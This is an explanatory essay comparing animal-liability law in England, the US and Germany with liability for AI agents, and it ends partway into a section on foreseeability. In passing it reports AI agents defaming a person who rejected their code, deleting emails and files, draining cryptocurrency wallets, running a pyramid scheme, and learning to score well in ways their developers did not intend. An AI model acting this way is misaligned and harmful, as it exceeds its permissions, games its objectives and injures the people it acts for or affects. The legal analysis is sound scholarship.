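# Comparing AI systems with animals in arguments about responsibility and foreseeable harm

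## How the law treats harm done by animals

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) systems and animals are common in arguments about who should answer for harm that a machine causes without being told to. A dog that bites a passer-by acts on its own, but its owner may have to pay even if they neither ordered nor wanted the bite. Lawyers and philosophers use this fact to argue that the independence of an AI system does not, by itself, excuse the people who build or deploy it. The strength of the argument depends on the details of animal law, under which an owner's liability varies with the species, what the owner knew, the country and, in Germany, whether the animal is kept for the owner's work or livelihood.

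The rules on harm done by animals are part of tort law, which covers when one person must compensate another for harm, not when someone should be punished.

### The basic terms

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016), a chapter of an English tort textbook, describes one of the few successful negligence claims against an animal's owner. A farmer kept cattle behind a gate that walkers on a public footpath used and could leave open. The gate led to a derelict farm, where most of the gates would not shut, and then to a road. The cattle got out and a car hit them. No animal had strayed from the farmer's fields in 36 years, but the court found the farmer negligent because it would have cost little to chain and lock the gate and give walkers another way over.

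Under *strict liability*, a defendant is liable for harm even if they took all reasonable care. For example, the keeper of an escaped tiger must pay for the harm it causes, however well built the cage was.

Harm is *foreseeable* if, before the event, a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind. Negligence claims over animals often fail because the harm was not foreseeable. In *Whippey v Jones* (2009), a Great Dane weighing about 79 kilograms bounded out from behind a bush and knocked a runner down a riverbank, breaking his ankle. The dog had never jumped up at anyone before, and the most he had done was bark at people from a few metres away. The court held that a bare possibility of injury is not enough for negligence, and that a reasonable handler would have had no reason to expect this injury.

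A *keeper* is a person who owns or has charge of an animal and is legally responsible for the harm it does. An animal can have several keepers at once, such as the owner of a horse and the rider who looks after it.

The keeper's knowledge matters a good deal, and lawyers distinguish two kinds. *Actual knowledge* is what a person does know, as when a farmer has watched a bull charge at walkers. *Constructive knowledge* is what a court treats a person as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. In *Draper v Hodder* (1972), seven Jack Russell terriers ran on to a neighbour's property and bit an infant more than a hundred times. The experts could cite no earlier attack of this kind by Jack Russells. But the owner knew that the dogs roamed as a pack and raided dustbins together, and the court held him liable in negligence because he should have foreseen the danger to a small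 child who met them.

### Wild and domestic animals

The common law, which judges in England and its former colonies developed case by case, distinguishes between wild and domestic animals. Keepers of wild animals are strictly liable for harm the animals cause, meaning they are liable even if they took reasonable care. Keepers of domestic animals are strictly liable only if they knew the particular animal had a dangerous tendency. Otherwise, they are liable only if they were negligent.

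*Filburn v People's Palace and Aquarium Co* (1890) is the standard authority for wild animals. An elephant on show at an amusement park attacked a visitor, and the owners had to pay. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned, in a passage that the Court of Appeal adopted in *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), that "People must not be wiser than the experience of mankind." If experience shows that a class of animals is dangerous, anyone who keeps one takes the risk of whatever damage it does, even though some individuals may be tame. If experience shows that the class is harmless, a person may keep one without that risk, unless he knows that this particular animal is likely to do harm. Lawyers call this last condition the *known-propensity rule*, or *scienter*, from the Latin for "knowingly".

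A later elephant case shows how firmly judges applied the rule for the class of animal, even to a tame individual. The entry for *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957) in the catalogue of the ICLR, England's official law reporters, describes the animal as a "tame Burmese circus elephant". According to Casebriefs' summary of the case, a married couple had a booth on the walkway that the circus elephants used, and their manager sat beside it with a dog, which the circus's rules forbade. The dog barked, and a frightened elephant trampled the couple. The circus was strictly liable despite its rule against dogs and the elephant's training.

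The judge decides which class an animal falls into as a question of law, and the answer can vary by jurisdiction. A court in Upper Burma, where people worked with elephants every day, thought it would be plainly unjust to apply *Filburn* there and required the claimant to prove negligence.

In *McQuaker*, a visitor to a zoo was feeding apples to a camel when it caught his hand in its teeth and crushed it. The judges accepted evidence that camels no longer lived wild anywhere in the world, so the camel was a domestic animal. The visitor therefore had to prove that the zoo's owner knew that this camel bit, and he could not. He also argued that a zoo owner should be presumed to know the habits of camels in general. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the law allows such a presumption, because the evidence that camels tend to bite was too weak to support one. The complaint that the fence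 was flimsy failed for much the same reason, since an owner who does not know that an animal may bite has no duty to build a fence against biting. Lord Justice Scott expressed sympathy for the visitor, but the claim failed.

Under the known-propensity rule, the keeper's knowledge need not come from an earlier bite, so the claim people sometimes make that every dog gets one free bite is slightly wrong. Mulheron notes that hearsay is enough, and that in one case a nine-year-old girl's knowledge sufficed to make her father liable.

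The common law in the United States drew the same distinction. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016), an essay by a lawyer who writes about AI, illustrates it with a pet called Fang that kills a neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the owner pays even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbour may get nothing without proof that Fang had been violent before.

For a wild animal, the court considers what the species is likely to do, not whether anyone could have predicted this animal's act. Evidence that nothing of the kind had ever happened would not have helped the circus, because the keeper took on the risk by choosing to keep an elephant. With a domestic animal, the same evidence may win the case for the keeper. Treating "animal law" as one rule leaves out this difference.

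### The Animals Act 1971

The UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules in England and Wales. It keeps two classes but defines them differently. A "dangerous species" is one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or are likely to cause severe damage if they cause any. The old test took account of domestication anywhere in the world, which is why camels counted as domestic. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes, even if the keeper did not know it was dangerous.

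The statutory definition of a keeper covers anyone who owns or possesses the animal, as well as the head of a household in which a child under sixteen owns or possesses it. A person who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, so an escape does not end the responsibility.

For every other species, including dogs, horses and cattle, section 2(2) makes the keeper strictly liable only if the claimant proves three conditions.

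Condition (a) requires damage of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it. "Likely" means "reasonably to be expected", as the High Court explained in *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), and the judge must assess this from the position before the accident, without reasoning back from the injury. A placid history therefore helps the keeper only on the first alternative, as it helped Hector's owner. On the second, judges usually accept that any harm from a guard dog or a heavy animal would be severe, but there are exceptions. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), an expert agreed that hundreds of people fall off horses every week with nothing worse than soft-tissue injuries, and two of the three judges thought that severe injury from such a fall was not to be expected.

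Condition (b) requires that the likelihood of the damage, or of its being severe, come from characteristics that are not normally found in the species, or "are not normally so found except at particular times or in particular circumstances". A horse with a terror of farm machinery met the condition because horses in general have no such terror. A dog that attacked people carrying handbags also met it. The quoted words cover traits that the whole species shares but shows only occasionally, such as the fierceness of a bitch with a litter. The judges in *Mirvahedy* disagreed about how broadly to interpret those words.

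Condition (c) requires actual knowledge of the characteristics. The knowledge can be the keeper's own, or that of an employee in charge of the animal or a child under sixteen in the household who is also its keeper. The courts have relaxed this requirement by accepting knowledge of the species in place of knowledge of the individual animal. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a docile horse with no history of rearing reared and fell on a young rider. The owners of the yard were liable because, as experienced horse people, they knew that any horse of its kind can rear.

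Liability still has a limit. In *McKenny v Foster* (2008), a cow whose calf had just been weaned climbed over a high livestock gate, cleared a twelve-foot cattle grid and reached a road, where a car hit her and a passenger died. She had stayed calm when two earlier calves were weaned. Nobody knew of any cow that could jump like that, and the claim failed both on condition (c) and in negligence. Lord Scott pointed out that a test based on knowledge has the awkward result that a novice who knows nothing about animals is more likely to escape liability than a professional.

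A keeper facing strict liability under the Act has a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault, if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, or, in some circumstances, if the victim was trespassing. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025), a practitioner's note on a rider who fell from a horse and lost under section 2, quotes the trial judge on fifty years of complaints from judges and academics about the Act's drafting.

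### Mirvahedy v Henley

The leading case on section 2(2) is *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Shortly after midnight one night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the hotel he managed in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. It was one of three that Andrew and Susan Henley kept in a field about a mile away. Something had terrified the horses, but nobody found out what. They had pushed over an electric wire fence and a wooden one, trampled through bracken, and run 300 yards up a track and almost a mile along a minor road before reaching the dual carriageway where Mirvahedy was driving.

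Mirvahedy's negligence claim failed because the trial judge found nothing wrong with the fencing, leaving only the claim under the Act. Both sides agreed that condition (a) was met, and the Henleys did not contest the finding that they knew how horses behave in a panic. The only issue on appeal was whether condition (b) makes a keeper strictly liable when the animal did only what any animal of its species would do in the same circumstances.

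Three of the five judges, Lord Nicholls, Lord Hobhouse and Lord Walker, held that the keepers were strictly liable. They reasoned that horses bolt through fences and into cars only when something has badly frightened them, so this was a characteristic found only "in particular circumstances", as the section requires. Lord Slynn and Lord Scott dissented. Lord Scott thought that strict liability should apply only to abnormal characteristics that the keeper knew the animal had. In his view, the law of negligence should cover harm from a domestic animal behaving normally, and Mirvahedy had already lost his negligence claim.

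The best argument for the dissent came from the trial judge, and Lord Nicholls set it out fairly. Since every time is a particular time and every circumstance a particular circumstance, condition (b) is met whether the animal's conduct was unusual for its species or usual for the species in those circumstances. On that argument, the condition seems to exclude nothing. Lord Nicholls replied with the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on somebody. The keeper is not strictly liable, because the harm comes from the cow's weight, which all cows have at all times. The example shows that the condition excludes some cases, though rather few.

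The history of the section gives some support to both readings. The Law Commission, the official body whose 1967 report led to the Act, wanted to treat a person who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian like a person who keeps a tiger, which fits Lord Scott's view. But the Commission's draft clause, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), did not contain the disputed words about particular times and circumstances. Parliament changed the wording, and judges have to apply the text that it passed. The majority's reading of that text seems more natural, but it has narrowed the legal gap between wild and domestic animals, as a judge in *Turnbull* later complained.

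Lord Nicholls thought the court could not settle the matter on policy grounds, because weighing policy was Parliament's job, but he did set out the choice. One view is that people who keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the loss. The other is that the ordinary behaviour of common animals is part of the give and take of life, and everyone must put up with it unless there is negligence.

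The Act made the Henleys liable because they knew how horses behave when frightened, even though no one could have predicted that their horses would panic that night, or what would frighten them.

However, the animal must actually have panicked. In *Schoultz*, a taxi struck a mare called Lowri on a fast road before dawn, leaving a passenger with severe brain injuries. The High Court required proof that severe fright had caused Lowri's behaviour and that this behaviour had caused the injuries. According to the riding magazine Horse & Hound, the judge found that the horses had probably walked out over collapsed fencing and that Lowri was likely "stationary and calm" when the taxi hit her. A calm horse in the wrong place is dangerous only because of its size, as with Lord Nicholls's cow.

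### American and German rules

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, publishes Restatements, which set out the common law as rules that US courts often adopt. Section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to cause personal injury unless restrained. For all other animals, Section 23 makes an owner or possessor strictly liable if they know or have reason to know that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from those tendencies.

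Section 23 differs from the English Act in two main ways. First, "reason to know" covers people who have the relevant facts but fail to draw the obvious conclusion, so it is slightly broader than actual knowledge, though it imposes no duty to inquire. Second, the tendency must be abnormal for the category of animal, and section 23 does not add the English Act's wording about particular circumstances. Bolting in terror is normal for horses, so on the facts of *Mirvahedy*, an American court that followed section 23 would require the driver to prove negligence, as Lord Scott wanted.

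Many American states have dropped the knowledge requirement for dogs by statute. Section 3342 of California's Civil Code makes a dog's owner liable to anyone it bites in a public place, or lawfully on private property, regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or what the owner knew. The statute covers only bites, so someone injured when a dog knocked them down would still have to sue under the common law.

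Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper of an animal liable if it kills or injures a person or damages property. The general rule covers wild and domestic species alike, regardless of what the keeper knew. The courts apply it where the harm comes from the animal's unpredictable, self-directed behaviour. The unpredictability that an English keeper might offer as an excuse is therefore close to being the reason for liability in Germany.

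The same section makes an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood. The keeper is not liable if he proves that he supervised the animal with proper care, or that the damage would have happened even with such care. In effect, this is a negligence rule under which the keeper has to prove that he was not negligent. This milder rule favours people who make money from their animals. A farmer can avoid liability for damage done by his dairy cow by proving that he was careful, but a family cannot use that defence for its pet dog.

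### Why an AI system can surprise its makers

Nobody writes out an animal's behaviour in advance, and the same is largely true of an AI system's. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and an unwelcome result can usually be traced to one of them. The developer of a modern AI system instead writes a training procedure. A computer runs the system on a vast number of examples or practice tasks and, after each batch, slightly adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that its outputs come closer to the examples or earn a higher score. The resulting behaviour is spread across numbers that nobody chose or can simply read. In situations unlike those it trained on, the system extends the patterns it has learned, and may do so in ways its developer never considered. It may also have learned a way of scoring well that differs from what the developer meant the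 score to measure. The possible harm is greater with an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists several ways an agent can depart from its user's instructions, including plain error and instructions planted by an outsider. It also recounts the philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that manufacturers cannot foresee what such machines will do and are therefore hard to hold responsible. The Henleys also could not foresee what their horses would do that night, but they lost their case because they knew how frightened horses tend to behave.

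## What the comparison claims and which animal it invokes

The argument from animals to AI systems is short, and people who use it often leave out some of the steps. In full, it goes like this:

1. Animals act on their own, and their keepers cannot fully predict what they will do.
2. The law still makes keepers liable for harm that their animals cause.
3. Some AI systems also act on their own, and the people behind them cannot fully predict what they will do.
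4. Therefore, the independence of an AI system should not, by itself, excuse the people behind it.

*Are robots like animals?* (Danaher, 2019), a blog post by a legal scholar, illustrates the first two steps with a horse that breaks loose as its owner leads it through a village and runs wild in the farmers' market. Even the best trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, but the common view is that the owner is responsible, either under strict liability or for negligence. People who favour the comparison apply the same reasoning to a robot whose programmer could not have predicted its behaviour.

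The second step is true only with qualifications. The zoo owner in *McQuaker* owed nothing for the camel's bite, and the runner in *Whippey v Jones* lost his negligence claim against the Great Dane's owner. Both defendants won because they had no good reason to expect the harm. Neither could have won just by showing that the animal had acted on its own. The conclusion needs the words "by itself" because animal law does not support a stronger claim.

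Another gap is that the second step describes what the law does, while the conclusion is about what the law should do. The rules on animals might be bad, or the reasons for them might not apply to software. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that whatever justifies making keepers pay also applies to the people behind AI systems. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) justifies strict liability on the ground that someone has created a source of danger that is likely to cause harm and that they can control. A company that sets an AI agent to work arguably creates a source of danger, much as a showman does by bringing an elephant to an amusement park. It is harder to say whether the company can control the agent. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the whole comparison partly because people build robots but only train animals.

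### Four conclusions people draw

People use the comparison to argue for at least four conclusions: that someone should pay the victim, that someone deserves moral blame, that someone is guilty of a crime, and that nobody should run such a system without a licence. The premises support the first conclusion much better than the other three.

Tort law is about compensation, so the argument supports conclusions about compensation more directly than any others. Even then, it removes only one excuse and does not establish who should pay or whether the victim must prove negligence. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that AI systems, like dogs, can injure people but remain objects in law, so they cannot bear responsibility for the damage they cause. There may still be no person or company that is liable, in which case the victim bears the loss, as the man with the crushed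 hand did in *McQuaker*.

Being legally liable does not make a keeper morally to blame. The Henleys were liable for Mirvahedy's injuries even though the trial judge found nothing wrong with their fences, and one can agree with that result without thinking that they behaved badly. A negligent keeper may well deserve some blame, but for carelessness, which has to be proved separately. A few philosophers have used dogs to draw conclusions about a machine's own responsibility. One of them is John Sullins, whose paper "When is a robot a moral agent?" considers how to assign moral responsibility when several agents are involved. A critique published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rejects his comparison between dogs and machines, and the idea that a robot can carry part of the responsibility, on the ground that machinery is a direct product of human intervention. Whoever is right, the law on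 animals does not support Sullins, because it makes the keeper pay regardless of whether the dog was to blame.

The comparison with animals gives even less support for criminal guilt. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* explains that tort law mostly compares a defendant's conduct with an objective standard, while criminal law mostly looks at the defendant's state of mind. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and is shocked to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people through a freelancing website to run it. On Krook's analysis, the user is not guilty under traditional criminal law, because they never intended a crime. The rule that made the Henleys pay cannot establish that intention. A legislature could create an offence that requires no intention, and Krook wants some offences of this kind, but the main argument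 for them, that without liability there is no deterrent, does not depend on the comparison with animals.

Licensing restricts what people may do before any harm occurs. Ordinary liability rules let a person keep an elephant as long as they pay for the damage it does. Britain also requires a licence to keep a dangerous wild animal and bans some types of dog, but under statutes separate from those liability rules. Someone who wants licences for AI systems can cite those statutes as a model, but would have to show that paying victims afterwards is not enough, perhaps because the harm could be larger than any company could pay for.

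### An answer to one excuse

Danaher suggests a more modest use for the comparison, whose value may depend on whom one is arguing with. It "might be quite helpful" with someone who thinks that robot manufacturers should not be liable because robots are autonomous. Owners are already liable for animals that are at least partly autonomous, and a reminder of this may make that person reconsider. Danaher calls this a minor point, but it seems to be the most secure use of the comparison.

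The excuse that an AI system acted on its own relies on a general principle, that nobody is liable for what an autonomous thing does. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that principle, and a dog is one because it acts on its own and its owner is sometimes liable for what it does. It doesn't matter to this argument that a dog is alive, feels pain and wasn't designed by anyone.

An opponent could argue for a weaker principle, that independence excuses only when there is enough of it, and add that an AI agent that plans for days and hires people is more independent than any dog. This has some merit, since parents are not generally liable for what their adult children do, however predictable it was. But a victim can sue the adult child instead, which is not possible with a dog, or with an AI system as long as the law continues to treat it as an object. The opponent would have to explain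 why a victim should lose the usual defendant without gaining another.

The comparison is much weaker against other excuses. A developer may say that nobody could have expected this kind of harm, or that a customer had removed the safeguards. Animal law recognises versions of both excuses, so comparing an AI system to a dog does not refute either.

### Which rule each writer borrows

Writers on robots have compared them with animals since at least 2009, but they have not all drawn on the same part of animal law. In a passage that Danaher quotes from their 2009 conference paper *Robots as Animals*, Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu propose that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, much like the owner of a domesticated animal. This negligence rule is fairly mild, since an owner who supervised the machine properly would owe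 nothing.

The comparison also requires some idea of what proper supervision is. Most people roughly know what it means for a dog, such as using a lead near traffic and keeping the gate shut. It is less clear for an AI agent. Krook points out that an agent may take hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and that the technology would become very slow if a person had to review each one. Reviewing only the critical decisions is difficult because it is often hard to tell which those are. Sending an email, for example, is usually routine but becomes critical if the email leaks a company's secrets.

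A year later, all three returned to the subject, with Micaela Gomez as a fourth author, in *Liability in Robotics* (Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues, 2010). The important distinction was now between dangerous robots and safe ones. They drew on the treatment of dangerous dogs to suggest that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous robots. Their proposal had moved from compensation to regulation and drew on different laws.

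Scherer, writing about AI systems in general, borrowed the common-law distinction between wild and domestic animals, under which a wolf's owner is liable for harm in cases where a Chihuahua's owner might not be. He suggested that the law could treat particularly risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and treat systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like domestic ones. His essay also considered four other models, the corporation, the employee, the child and the prisoner, each of which treats the system as some kind of person. Only the animal model lets a court deal with independent behaviour without giving the system any rights or duties, which may be a large part of its appeal to lawyers.

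Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broader argument in *The New Breed* (2021). She argues that people think badly about robots because they keep comparing them with humans, and that one result is "strange questions over how to assign responsibility for harm". She thinks animals are a better comparison because people have long relied on creatures that sense, learn, make their own decisions and sometimes behave unpredictably. Farmers used oxen to plough, and navies trained dolphins to find mines. People have also had to decide who was responsible when animals did harm. Courts in earlier centuries put animals on trial, sometimes with defence lawyers, and sentenced some of them to death. People no longer think such punishment makes sense, and this history is a useful warning to anyone who wants to punish a robot.

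Darling says explicitly that robots and animals are not the same, since animals can feel and a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender does. Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023) describe her book's approach as an ethics of responsibility and accountability based on people's historical relations with animals. This approach works well for getting people to stop blaming the machine itself, but it is less useful to a judge, who has to apply one rule, because the history of those relations contains many different rules.

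Krook comes closest to drafting a statute. He suggests that a user who releases an AI agent "into the wild" may be doing something like letting a wild animal loose, and that lawmakers could adapt the Animals Act 1971 to cover it. The user would be the keeper, and would be strictly liable for the resulting harm if they knew that the agent was a "dangerous species" of its kind. It might be one because it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or ran on an openly available model that nobody had properly tested for misuse.

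This proposal combines two rules that the Act keeps apart, so a legislator who liked it would have to choose between them. The keeper's knowledge matters under section 2(2) but not under section 2(1), the rule for dangerous species. Krook's own illustration, a dog known to have attacked people near a farm, belongs under section 2(2). Krook concedes that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, in which case the user would not know of any danger and would escape liability. This is a real weakness if the proposal follows section 2(2), but under section 2(1) the agent's clean record would be irrelevant, just as the tameness of the circus elephant was in *Behrens*.

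Comparing an AI agent to an escaped animal is also a little misleading. A keeper can be liable under the Act for an animal that never got out, and someone who deliberately releases a tiger has done something much worse than lose it. Most users of AI agents give the agent a task and leave it to work, which is more like sending a dog out to herd sheep on its own than like losing or releasing a tiger.

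A person can reject the animal comparison and still support strict liability. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) argues for strict liability for AI accidents and considers comparisons with products, animals, electronic persons and slaves. Lior prefers to compare an AI system with a human agent who acts for someone else. The person the system acts for would then be liable, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs at work.

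### The canine framework

The most developed attempt to choose an animal comes from Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, who began using dogs and wolves to teach students about self-driving cars. He has since expanded the idea with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, and Josh Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Weinstock explained it in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

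The framework places an AI agent on two scales, which together give four classes. *Domesticity* is the agent's relationship to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it. *Dangerousness* is how much harm the agent can do.

| Class | Domesticity | Dangerousness | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | High | Low | An Air Canada chatbot offered a discount that the airline did not want to honour, and the customer sued |
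| Pitbull | High | High | Military AI systems, which have a clear owner who needs to train them to behave |
| Fox | Low | Low | An agent spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code for an open-source project |
| Wolf | Low | High | An agent with no clear owner is able to empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock adds another kind, the stray dog. This is an agent that is still running, with nothing useful to do, after somebody set it up for a task and forgot about it.

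People find the wolf class the hardest to believe in. Normally, if a person makes an AI agent, and that agent makes another, responsibility still leads back to the person. Weinstock and his colleagues expect that in some cases thousands of layers of agents will report to one another, so that nobody can connect the harm to anyone's decision. They propose bringing these wild agents under human rules. A bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, and a shopping site could let agents browse but not buy. Weinstock also raises the possibility of some form of legal personhood for AI systems, so that they could sue and be sued, but the comparison doesn't extend to this proposal because wolves can't be held liable for damages.

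The framework is easy to remember and good at separating two questions people often confuse: how bad the harm could be and whether anyone can be held responsible for it. But it has some problems as a way of deciding who is liable.

Domesticity combines having an identifiable owner with being under control, but an agent can have one without the other. Krook discusses users who hide behind a proxy server or a shell company. An agent run by such a user may do exactly as it is told, but the victim has nobody to sue. In the opposite case, a well-known company might lose control of its agent completely, and the victim would still know whom to sue. The framework gives each agent a high score on one half of the definition and a low score on the other.

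The dangerousness scale has no fixed points either. Weinstock's example of high danger is an emptied cryptocurrency wallet, but elsewhere in the same interview he lists such a theft among the "relatively limited and trivial examples" of what agents have done so far. Both descriptions are reasonable, because losing a wallet is a disaster for its owner but minor compared with losing a power grid, which Weinstock also considers possible. But a court would need to know where the line was to decide whether an agent was a fox or a wolf.

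Most of the examples also describe what an agent did, and the class partly reflects the outcome. A liability rule has to classify the agent by what people could have expected beforehand. The High Court in *Schoultz* warned against reasoning back from the injury to what an animal was likely to do, and it would be easy to make that mistake here. Before the event, the agent that spread the rumours was presumably just a program for contributing code.

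### Two meanings of "wolf"

The largest difficulty is that Weinstock's framework and the common law use the same animals to mean different things. The common-law rule on wild animals applies to people who keep them, so Scherer's wolf has an owner, who is held liable more readily than a dog's owner would be. In Weinstock's framework, a wolf has no owner, so a person it bites has no one to sue. Calling an AI system a wolf could therefore mean that its owner is strictly liable or that nobody is liable.

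The same confusion appears in arguments about military systems. Scherer would treat autonomous weapons like wild animals because the weapons are so risky. Weinstock groups military AI with pitbulls because it has a clear owner. They do not disagree about the facts, but Scherer's comparison is about risk and Weinstock's is about ownership. It helps to know which sense a writer means, and a switch partway through an argument is a reason for suspicion.

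Animal law also leaves fewer cases than the framework does in which nobody is responsible. Under the Animals Act, a keeper who loses an animal remains responsible for it. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the person who set up a stray agent and forgot about it would still be its keeper. The anonymous owner of a fox would also be liable, if identified. In these cases the difficulty is proving who the keeper is, and a collar identifying the keeper would largely solve it. Only an agent at the bottom of a thousand layers of agents might plausibly have no keeper, although somebody still started the first agent.

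### A species with no history

A judge classifying an animal can rely on people's long experience with animals. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and have known for almost as long that elephants can crush people. *Filburn* made this experience the test. The Animals Act also relies on it, because people can only learn what the adults of a species are likely to do by observing some of them.

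A new AI model has almost no history of this kind. Its developer may replace it within a year, and the replacement may behave differently, so a good record for one version is only weak evidence about the next. Scherer's proposal deals with systems that are obviously risky and those that have proved safe, but most new systems are in neither group when they first go on sale.

Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose a default. If the law treats a new system as wild until experience shows otherwise, its owner pays for early accidents, and some useful systems may never reach the market. If the law treats it as domestic until someone knows of a dangerous tendency, the first victims may have to bear their own losses. The second approach is tolerable for dogs because people already know roughly what a dog can do, but it is harder to defend for a system that nobody has had time to understand.

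Two things partly make up for the lack of history. First, some warning signs do not depend on anyone having been hurt. Some of Krook's signs of a dangerous species, such as missing safeguards or a lack of testing, could be checked on the day of release. Second, software can build up a record much faster than a species can. Weinstock notes that only the available computing power limits the number of AI agents. If a million copies of an agent are at work, people may learn more about them in a month than they would about one horse in a lifetime. But a bad tendency may also appear in many places at once, before anyone has had time to learn from the first case.

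### Breeds and individuals

Labels such as "pitbull" may also predict little about an individual, even among real dogs. Kathleen Morrill and colleagues reported in a 2022 study of dog genetics that breed explains only a small part of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs.

Robots seem to vary in a similar way. Ugo Pagallo, of the University of Turin's law school, observes that robots of the same model will behave differently depending on how complex their surroundings are and how people train, treat and manage them. This counts against the approach of Kelley and colleagues if it means banning robots by model. Such a ban would cover many harmless robots and miss some dangerous ones.

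This objection has limits, because the law on wild animals never depended on predicting what an individual would do. That is why the circus had to pay for the harm its tame elephant caused. A label that is a poor guide to temperament can still be a good guide to how severe an injury would be. A Pomeranian may be as bad-tempered as a pitbull, but its mouth is much smaller, so its bite would do less damage. This suggests reading the dangerousness scale as a measure of the worst an agent could plausibly do, and looking elsewhere for evidence of how likely it is to do it.

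Two dogs of the same breed have different genes and upbringings, but two copies of an AI model can be identical. Identical copies behave differently because of their instructions, the information they receive and what they can access. Knowing which model an agent runs on may therefore be quite informative about its general tendencies, but much less so about what it will do in a particular job.

### What the system can reach

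An AI system's capacity for harm depends heavily on what people connect it to, while a dog's comes mostly from the dog itself. Weinstock argues that an agent with access to money is much more dangerous than one without. His examples of harm by "Clawdbots", a kind of agent that ordinary people can run, include deleting people's emails in bulk and stealing from a cryptocurrency wallet, which an agent could not have done without access to the wallet, whatever its tendencies.

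Krook gives the example of a defamatory image. If a system that only generates images produced one, a person would still have to decide whether to send it to anyone, but an agent with an email account can send it to a journalist straight away. If the user also provides a payment card and a login for a freelancing site, the agent can hire people to drive cars, move objects and meet other people in person. A site called RentAHuman already offers agents this service. In February 2026, an agent used it to advertise for somebody to meet its user, David, outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could hire people for harmful errands in the same way, and they might not know what they were contributing to.

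This makes it hard to assign a general-purpose model to any one class. The same model can answer a child's homework questions for one customer and manage another's bank account. It would be a mistake to call the model a Pomeranian because most people use it harmlessly, or a wolf because somebody could give it the means to do great damage. The classification should cover the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions. A deployer or user can therefore change which animal is the right comparison without changing the model. If an agent has drafted emails for a year without trouble, that record has some value, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do once somebody gives it a payment card.

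## When unexpected behaviour counts as foreseeable

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its shared files and asks it to free up storage space. The agent deletes a client's tax records, and the client has to pay an accountant to reconstruct them. Nobody told the agent to touch the records, and nobody at the company imagined that it would. When the client sues for negligence, the company argues that it could not have foreseen the deletion.

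Whether this answer works depends on what the company had to foresee. It could not have predicted that the agent would delete that client's folder that afternoon, but it could easily have predicted that a program with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so behaviour can surprise everybody and still count as foreseeable. Courts disagree about how broadly to define the kind of harm.

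### Four levels of description

| What a person might foresee | In the storage example | Does negligence usually require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact act | The agent deletes this client's tax records on a Tuesday afternoon | No |
| The kind of act | The agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete | Sometimes, when the defendant blames the system's own act for the harm |
| The kind of harm | A client loses data and pays to replace it | Yes |
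| The chain of events | A colleague had moved the records to a folder called "old", and the agent emptied it | No, unless some new and unexpected cause takes over |

A foreseeable kind of act often leads to a foreseeable kind of harm, but either can be foreseeable without the other. Office agents routinely send emails, yet an email might cause a harm that nobody had thought of. An agent might also empty a customer's account by a method that no one had imagined, and the customer would still suffer a familiar kind of harm, the loss of money.

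In negligence cases, courts use foreseeability to help decide whether the defendant should have taken more care and, if so, which consequences the defendant must pay for. Lawyers call the second question *remoteness*. Four cases about fire and explosion show how judges answer it.

### Oil, a lamp, a furnace and a rat

In *Re Polemis* (1921), an English court held that a careless person was liable for every direct result of the carelessness, foreseeable or not. Stevedores had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The ship's charterers were liable for the whole loss, even though nobody could reasonably have expected a spark.

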